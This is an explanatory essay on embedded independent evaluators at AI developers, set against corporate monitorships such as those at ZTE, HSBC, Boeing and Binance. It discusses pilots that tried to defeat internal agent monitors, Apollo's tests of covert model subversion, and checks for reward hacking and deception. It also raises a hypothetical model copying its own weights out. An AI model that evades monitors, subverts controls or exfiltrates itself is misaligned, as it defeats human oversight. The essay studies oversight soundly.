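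METR has also tried to look beyond single models by asking companies for internal information. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR received the unredacted report, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then assessed whole companies, including whether AI agents inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to start operating without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire, and METR drew on its first embedded exercise, at Anthropic. METR still had to take many of the answers on trust, as PwC did at Facebook.

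An embedded evaluator can compare several kinds of evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends combining access to working systems, staff and documents. For example, if a document states that a monitor covers all of a developer's AI agents, an evaluator could run a harmless test agent to see whether the monitor detects it, then ask the engineer on duty what usually happens to an alert. The evaluator might find that the document is accurate about the monitor but learn from the engineer that nobody has opened the alerts for months.

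### Four engagements

| Engagement | People | Time | Access | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor and secure internal AI agents | Trying to defeat those systems |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A small team | Six days | Records of what the agents did, and answers from staff | The Hugging Face incident |
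| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six | Ongoing | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Risks from Anthropic's models, starting with how much AI speeds up its research |
| Four organizations at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six from Apollo Research, plus staff from Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the organization | Whether models act against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice |

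METR's pilot in March is the best evidence so far that evaluators embedded in a company find problems. In three weeks, one person discovered several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider testing the public product would almost certainly have missed it. However, the pilot covered only part of Anthropic's safeguards and provides little evidence about the rest.

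The investigation at OpenAI was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, planned to spend two days there. OpenAI agreed to two more visits after drafts of the evaluators' report revealed gaps in the evidence. The evaluators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of records. ZTE's accountants needed to ask the same question, although anyone who asks it still relies on the company under investigation for the answer.

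The evaluators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. An investigator with six days to review thousands of logs may have no better option, but may also miss a crucial log.

Anthropic announced METR's longer engagement on October 15. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment and desks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and the biological risk specialist SecureBio. It has had early discussions with Hugging Face, which could bring in people who have experienced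 such an incident as victims.

METR published its first reports from this engagement on November 5, covering the automation of Anthropic's research. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. The evaluators had far more information than any outsider but still had to make a difficult judgment, because a company's internal data may not contain a clear answer.

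OpenAI's agreements, announced on November 16, divide the work among four organizations. The company calls them "embedded assessors". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
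2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

An outsider could prove any of these claims false, so they are much better promises than the White House accord's statement that controls should work "as intended". The third is the hardest to confirm because, although a single counterexample would disprove it, Apollo would need complete records of how OpenAI's staff have used the models to confirm it.

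METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. The two have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring. Starting in early December, the nonprofit research lab Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating.

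Goodfire, by contrast, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its work is a weak check on whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

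In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

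Anthropic has come closer to its promise. Its evaluators have access comparable to that of employees doing similar work, so if a manager keeps something from Anthropic's own risk team, METR may not see it either. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), critics still see possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation. The article also reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation above $2 trillion and that its investor presentation devoted a lot of space to safety. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason both to host evaluators and to dislike an alarming report.

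OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman described. Transluce, one of the organizations that signed, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read selected tests, training records and safety documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve each person Transluce sends.

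In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed able to speak to employees at all. Von Arx also objected that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

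This last restriction is probably the most damaging. An engineer who knows that a team switched off a monitor is unlikely to be on a list of approved contacts, and may not want to raise the matter with the company listening. Peiter Zatko, who made accusations against Twitter, had worked with its systems every day. Evaluators need to be able to hear from such people before they become whistleblowers.

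OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

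There are reasonable arguments for starting small. Charnock and colleagues, who favor embedding evaluators, acknowledge that internal messages mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy, and that employees may move sensitive conversations elsewhere if they know an evaluator is reading. But these difficulties already existed when Altman made his pledge in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it requires only that a company work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

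Apollo Research's position suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power. In September it argued that meaningful testing required the same access as an employee. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that without enough access, resources and influence over decisions, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much". Less than seven weeks later, Apollo accepted narrower access at OpenAI and called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. It did obtain the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, so readers will be able to judge how much they mattered.

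### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which offer a way to compare these engagements. Each level describes how much confidence an audit justifies, and higher levels rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
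| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with internal records, samples of training logs and interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and broken policies in the areas examined | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment, and problems in areas not examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
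| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the best current practice in January 2026, and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily in the methods. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, so some of the people proposing more thorough audits work for organizations that would carry them out.

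METR's pilot in March reached about AAL-1. It had deeper access to working monitoring systems than that level requires, but it lasted only three weeks and covered a narrow subject. The six-day investigation at OpenAI fell below AAL-1 because the evaluators could not test the model. The comparison is slightly unfair, since they were trying to explain one incident, and a good accident investigation need not assess the whole company.

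METR's current work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. METR has the right kind of access, but AAL-2 requires months of work, and METR published its first results three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. It had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so it already knew a good deal about the company. If METR keeps its access well into 2027, it should be able to meet AAL-2. AAL-3 would require several auditors with the authority to examine anything, whereas METR has the same access as one internal team.

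The agreements at OpenAI allow different depths of assessment. Apollo's four months and its access to training records could support an AAL-2 assessment of the four claims, although limits on interviews will make this harder. METR's study could reach similar depth for a single training run. Transluce's six-week project is closer to AAL-1, but with access to more internal documents than usual. Goodfire's work doesn't fit the scale well because it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers.

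Four partial assessments also don't add up to a thorough audit of the company. OpenAI focused this first phase on models' alignment and the safeguards around them during training and internal use, so all four organizations could report favorable results while someone was stealing the model weights. The scale does not call for continuous access to internal communications until AAL-3, so in an AAL-2 audit OpenAI could have withheld the Slack messages that Von Arx wanted evaluators to see, though an employee would find it hard to do the job without Slack.

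Even a complete AAL-2 audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. ZTE would have passed some of the audit's checks by supplying the falsified database it gave its accountants. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done anything similar, but an evaluator working at this level could not promise the public that the company it audited had not.

### Are they like bank examiners?

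Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work well, since both sit among the staff, learn how the business operates and try to spot risks before they harm the public. It fits much less well when the company refuses a request.

US law lets national bank examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it, or remove its executives. If Anthropic refuses METR's request for a document, METR can disclose the refusal or leave, but it cannot force anyone to comply. Anthropic could also dismiss METR after an unwelcome report, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

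Nuclear power is an even closer comparison. US rules require plant operators to give resident government inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, subject to the usual security and safety checks. Operators may not announce an inspector's arrival to the staff unless the inspector asks them to. This is the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, except that a nuclear operator could lose its license for withholding it.

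Supervisors with legal powers don't always use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. METR has one advantage over bank supervisors because it can publish its conclusions, while bank examination reports are normally confidential.

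A contract could give evaluators some of the powers they lack. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer give evaluators anything they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it explain that reason to them. Transluce has part of this protection because it can publish which requests OpenAI declined. But the developers that most need outside evaluators may be the ones that never wanted them, and only a government can compel those developers to accept them.

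### Secrets, staff time and a shortage of people

Embedded evaluators see information that would be very valuable to competitors. Without trying, they may overhear how engineers solved a training problem or notice how much computing power a project uses. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by having evaluators use company devices, checking what they take out of the building, and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to leak secrets than an employee, who can often leave for a rival immediately.

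Some of these protections make evaluations worse. If a developer records everything its evaluators open, it can see which problems they are close to finding. Keeping evaluators away from unrelated teams protects secrets, but the developer then decides which teams are unrelated. A separate security office could keep the activity records from the people under evaluation and release them only to investigate a suspected leak.

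Hosting evaluators can also expose a developer to legal risk. A federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an AI evaluator's notes in the same way. As long as embedding remains voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators, and even well-meaning companies may do so.

The developer's own staff also have to spend time vetting the evaluators, setting up their accounts, explaining the systems and removing personal data from documents. Tests on live systems can set off false alarms or interrupt real work. But an undetected weakness can do far more damage. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" and temporarily slowed its development of models.

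The shortage of evaluators will be harder to solve with money alone. METR, which took part in all four engagements, has a total staff of about 35. Placing permanent teams of six at six developers would take 36 people, roughly METR's entire staff. The evaluators would also need to understand security, model training and company decision-making. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

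Charnock and colleagues expect rising demand to attract more evaluators eventually. Until then, organizations may have to take people away from testing models before release or developing new tests. The work at OpenAI has already had too few people to read the evidence. Developers could help by agreeing on standard contracts and record formats, so that evaluators moving from one company to another don't have to spend their first weeks learning where everything is.

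## Who may read the findings, and whom the monitor can alert

Most monitors' reports never become public. The monitor sends them to a judge, a prosecutor or an agency, and the company's customers and employees learn little of what they contain. ZTE's court monitor, for example, filed every report under seal. AI developers have let their evaluators publish much more, but have kept some control over what they publish.

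### HSBC's sealed report

In late 2012 the British bank HSBC settled a US investigation into its weak controls against money laundering for $1.9 billion, according to American Banker's *HSBC monitor report will remain sealed, appeals court rules*. The settlement was a deferred-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises. A monitor reported on HSBC's progress, and a member of the public asked to see the report. Judge John Gleeson of Brooklyn ordered its release in January 2016, with some passages redacted. HSBC and the government appealed, and the report stayed sealed during the appeals.

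The appeal depended on whether the report was a "judicial document", one that is relevant and useful to a court's work. The public has a qualified constitutional right to read such documents. The law firm Patterson Belknap explains that Gleeson considered the report a judicial document because he was supervising the agreement and would need the report to decide how the case should end.

In July 2017 the appeals court unanimously disagreed. Cleary Gottlieb (2017), another law firm, reports that the judges found Gleeson had no authority to supervise how prosecutors carried out the agreement. According to a summary in Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), claiming that authority intruded on the executive branch's constitutional duty to enforce the law. The report was for prosecutors, so the public had no right to it.

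The judges were deciding who controlled the agreement, so their ruling offers little guidance on whether secrecy was wise. Anyone who wants a monitor's findings published should write that into the agreement at the start, as the parties to the 2012 mortgage settlement did.

### Candor, trade secrets and public reporting

The usual argument for keeping a monitor's reports secret is that people will be more candid. An employee may admit a mistake to a monitor but not to a newspaper, and a company that expects its failings to be made public may hand over only what it must. Reports can also contain trade secrets, or describe a weak control in enough detail for a criminal to exploit it. Anthropic gives similar reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work, saying that malicious actors could use some of the information and that details of its computing power and training are commercially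 sensitive.

These are good reasons to remove names, technical details and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, but much weaker reasons to hide whether the company kept its promises. The legal scholar Veronica Root Martinez has argued for public reporting of how monitorships turn out, because outsiders can't otherwise judge whether monitorships work.

Secrecy also protects the agency that receives the reports from public pressure. The FTC knew by 2015 that PwC had left some of Facebook's acquired businesses out of its assessment, but redactions kept the public from learning which ones. If the public had known, the agency might have found it harder to accept a written explanation and drop the matter.

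It is unclear how much publishing a monitor's findings reduces candor. The mortgage monitor published his reports and could still do his job, but banks' foreclosure paperwork is worth far less to a competitor than an AI developer's training methods.

### What AI evaluators may publish

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its August risk report, but did not. It has no veto under the arrangement it announced on October 15, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

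Anthropic can still require redactions. EconoTimes describes this power as covering certain sensitive findings, but in the assessment METR published in November, it covered any nonpublic information, which includes almost everything an embedded evaluator sees.

| Assessment | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether METR changed its conclusions |
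| METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research | Any nonpublic information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depend significantly on it |
| Apollo Research's project at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

Under terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

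Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records, or if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something relevant. The rule protects OpenAI from seeing misunderstandings or rumors published as fact. But when Apollo asks for the attestation, OpenAI learns what an employee has revealed, and if only three people knew about it, the company could probably work out who had talked.

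### The November assessment

METR's November report is the most important test of these terms so far, because it combined very deep access with heavy redaction. METR was trying to find out how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build better ones, which then help even more, progress could become too fast for anyone to check.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, starting in August, two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

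They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase in the growth rate.

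Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the estimate may have dropped because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

A reader with only these numbers could reasonably doubt that progress has doubled. METR's staff saw more evidence, including data on the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. The public can read the conclusion but not most of the evidence the staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

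Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions also covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might slow research down again. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting a report at all. That seems right for a first voluntary assessment, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement because the bottlenecks may determine how long governments have to respond.

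### Comparing the public and private versions

An evaluator who reads both the internal and public versions of a company's report can warn the public when the public one gives the wrong impression. METR did this in October, when Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal risk report, including examples the company had left out of the public version. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of its safeguards.

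That distinction matters a great deal because models will become more capable. Someone who read only Anthropic's public report would have been too confident in the part of the argument that must still hold when they do. METR could not publish the examples, but it could tell readers which conclusion they supported.

The August risk report also described the speed of research differently in its public and private versions. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly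 two" would have been more informative.

The company's public statement may have been literally true, but a second reader was still useful because the company had rounded an uncertain number in the more reassuring direction.

A report can also leave out evidence without marking the omission. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on internal tests, signs of acceleration and a staff survey, but only summarized the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

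METR found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer in the survey as a negative one. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the company had first got wrong.

### Whom an evaluator can alert

A report published every few months is too slow for some discoveries. An evaluator who finds that a model is copying its own weights to an outside server has to reach someone who can stop it that day.

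Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer name a senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, an evaluator would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's governance had failed to deal with them. The developer would also publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on progress.

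Telling management first makes sense for most problems, because most are accidents and the engineers responsible can fix them fastest. It would have been a bad rule at ZTE, where senior managers organized the deception. ZTE's plea agreement therefore let the monitor go straight to the Justice Department, and set a deadline of 14 business days for ordinary cases.

An AI agreement could use the same idea, with illustrative deadlines:

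1. The evaluator tells the accountable senior employee about any serious finding on the same day.
2. If the company has not fixed the problem or given a convincing explanation within a week, the evaluator tells the board.
3. If the problem remains after 14 business days, the evaluator must tell a named government agency.
4. The evaluator goes to the agency immediately if people outside the company are in danger or if senior managers appear to be involved.
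5. The public learns about the problem once publication would no longer help an attacker.

The monitor should be required to take the third step, reporting the company to the government. If reporting is optional, the monitor has to decide whether to damage its relationship with the company, and the company can press for more time. A fixed deadline leaves them nothing to negotiate. The agreement would also have to state that the developer's redaction rights don't apply to what the evaluator tells the agency.

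Under the White House accord, findings go no further than a committee of the developer's own board. A government can ask for more. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. A subpoena would not require METR to break its agreement, but Congress would first have to know there was something worth demanding. Requiring the monitor to alert an agency would cover cases in which nobody in government knows what to ask for.

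### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees often know about a problem long before an evaluator does, as Peiter Zatko did at Twitter. Whether they tell the evaluator depends partly on what happened to employees who reported problems before them.

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. They had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organization. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they were involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which OpenAI had brought in METR.

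The researchers replied on October 8 with an open letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal advisory groups, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI". They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

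ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more detail on both accounts. Korbak wrote that he was told he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

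OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share more than the company has approved, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who have caused it trouble. An independent reviewer who could read the messages and the policies might settle this fairly quickly, since METR would presumably have copies of whatever its staff received.

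The firings may discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators, even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three shared can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to give evaluators only the approved answer. Five weeks after the dispute, OpenAI announced agreements that let Apollo speak freely only to employees the company had approved.

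The law gives limited protection to people who report dangers from AI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to outside evaluators. Nuclear workers are in a better position because the inspectors at their plants work for a federal agency, and US rules forbid operators from punishing workers for giving that agency safety information.

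A developer could fill part of this gap by contract. It could promise in writing that employees may answer any question within the scope of an evaluation, require the evaluator to keep the answers confidential, and have someone outside the company review any decision to discipline an employee over a conversation with an evaluator. It could still punish leaks to competitors or the press. OpenAI would lose some control over what its evaluators hear, but they would be much more likely to learn that someone had switched off a monitor.

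### A full report, a public report and a note on the gaps

Because no single document can suit both a regulator and a competitor, an agreement can require the evaluator to write a full report for an authority, a redacted report for the public, and a note explaining what the redactions conceal.

| Document | Reader | Contents | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | A government authority with technical staff and the power to act | All the evidence, including the developer's confidential data | The authority may leak it or ignore it |
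| Public report | Anyone | Conclusions, methods, uncertainty and recommendations the developer has not carried out | It may be too general for other experts to check |
| Note on redactions | Anyone | What kind of evidence is missing, why, and whether it makes the conclusion stronger or weaker | Describing a secret may reveal it |

METR already writes much of what such a note would contain. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redactions, gave the reason for each and judged whether they were justified. Its November assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. An official who had read the full report could confirm that a vague description was fair.

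The note should also cover evidence that the developer left out without marking it. To find those omissions, the evaluator needs both versions of the developer's report. Anthropic provided both for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

AI evaluations mostly lack a full report that goes to an authority. At present the developer decides what is too sensitive to publish. Charnock and colleagues would narrow that right and leave editorial control with the evaluator, but an evaluator that depends on the developer for access may not want to contest a redaction. An authority with the full text could settle such disputes. It could also act on evidence that should never be public, such as a working method for disabling a safeguard.

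Developers would worry about leaks and public records requests. CFIUS handles comparable secrets, and Congress has exempted the material that companies file with CFIUS from those requests. An AI law could include the same exemption. It is harder to prevent officials from receiving the report and not acting on it, as Facebook's case showed. But outsiders would at least know from the public note that the authority had received a warning.

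Each redaction could also expire after 18 months unless the developer persuaded the authority to renew it, so that other researchers could eventually check whether METR had read the evidence correctly. Anthropic said in November it was concerned that the evidence could speed up other AI developers, but figures on computing power and training become much less useful to competitors as newer models replace the old ones.

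## How long monitoring lasts, and whether conduct stays changed

Most US monitorships end on a date that the government and the company set before the monitor started work. Since 2025 the Justice Department has also ended several of them early, while some CFIUS agreements have continued for years after the risk behind them faded. In all these cases, monitoring may end or continue for reasons that have little to do with the company's current conduct.

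### Boeing's expired agreement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight-control system, which led the agency to approve pilot training based on incomplete information. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion and build a program to prevent fraud. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge if Boeing kept its promises for three years. They did not ask for a monitor because, they said, the misconduct had not been pervasive. Boeing instead reported on its own progress.

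On January 5, 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers had opened the panel in Boeing's factory for a repair, and Boeing could not find a record of the work. That May, the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), which later settled the case, gives the reasons. Boeing had improved its anti-fraud program considerably but had not extended it far enough into manufacturing. Some workers removed parts without recording it, and others stamped jobs as complete when they were not. Boeing received hundreds of reports about improper stamping through its internal channels. It relied on these records when it certified to the FAA that an aircraft was airworthy, so a false stamp could lead Boeing to make a false statement to the government.

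A very useful clause in the 2021 agreement gave prosecutors six months after the term ended to decide whether Boeing had broken its promises during the term. Boeing disclosed false stamping at its South Carolina plant in April 2024, three months after the term ended. Without that clause, Boeing could have expected the charge to be dropped in January.

A monitor might have warned of the problems earlier, but only if assigned to review the right subjects. ZTE's court monitor was assigned to review export controls, not how the company won its contracts. A lawyer checking Boeing's dealings with the FAA could likewise have done the job without inspecting the factory, although a monitor who read the hundreds of internal complaints would have had reason to inspect it.

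### From a monitor to a consultant

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. According to OPB (2025), he objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor and that Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice. The deal that followed in May 2025 did not include a monitor.

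| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea, rejected | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | None | Independent monitor | Compliance consultant |
| Who chooses | Nobody | The government, subject to Boeing's veto | Boeing proposes, and the Justice Department approves or rejects |
| Length | Three years, plus six months to declare a breach | Three years of probation | Two years, which the department can extend by up to one year or cut short |
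| Criminal conviction | None if Boeing complied | Yes | None if Boeing complies |

The consultant must have no continuing financial interest in Boeing and cannot work for it for two years after the job ends. The consultant must report suspected crimes directly to prosecutors and tell them if Boeing withholds information without good cause. But Boeing decides which recommendations to follow, and the reports stay confidential unless the department decides otherwise or the law requires disclosure. The consultant may not review the substance of Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions, which the agreement leaves to the FAA.

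That division of labor makes sense if the FAA does its part, and the department cited the agency's closer oversight since January 2024 as a reason for the deal. It also means the consultant must assess whether the anti-fraud program extends to the factory without evaluating the work done there.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge O'Connor sharply criticized the government for trusting Boeing to fix its own culture with a consultant of its choice, after it had insisted on a monitor because Boeing could not do so. He agreed with the victims' families that the deal did not provide the accountability needed to protect the flying public. He still dismissed the charge, because a judge's disagreement with prosecutors is not enough to keep a prosecution going. An appeals court refused to intervene in March 2026 and declined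 to rehear the case in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

O'Connor could reject a flawed monitorship but not write a better one, and the agreement that followed was weaker than the plea deal he had turned down. The families also argued that the government had run out of time to bring the old charge again, which would leave it little to threaten Boeing with if the company broke the new agreement. O'Connor did not decide whether they were right. Anyone drafting a suspended sanction should settle in advance whether it can still be imposed after a breach.

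### Binance's two monitors

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, had more supervision than Boeing. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to violating anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws, agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and accepted two outside monitors. Frances McLeod of the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance would report to the Justice Department for three years, and Sharon Cohen Levin of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell would report to the Treasury's financial crimes agency for five. The Treasury also suspended a $150 million penalty, which it could collect if Binance failed to comply.

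In February 2026 several news organizations reported that Binance's own investigators had traced more than $1 billion, and by some accounts $1.7 billion, to wallets linked to Iran. Unchained reported that the money moved between March 2024 and August 2025. The agencies chose the monitors in May 2024, so most of it would have moved while Binance was under supervision. The news organizations also alleged that Binance had suspended or fired the investigators after they raised their findings.

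Binance denies that the departures were related to the findings and says it found no sanctions violations. It also argues that its own investigation uncovered the network. That would count in favor of its controls, since a company with no working compliance program would not have found anything. But how senior managers responded to the finding matters more.

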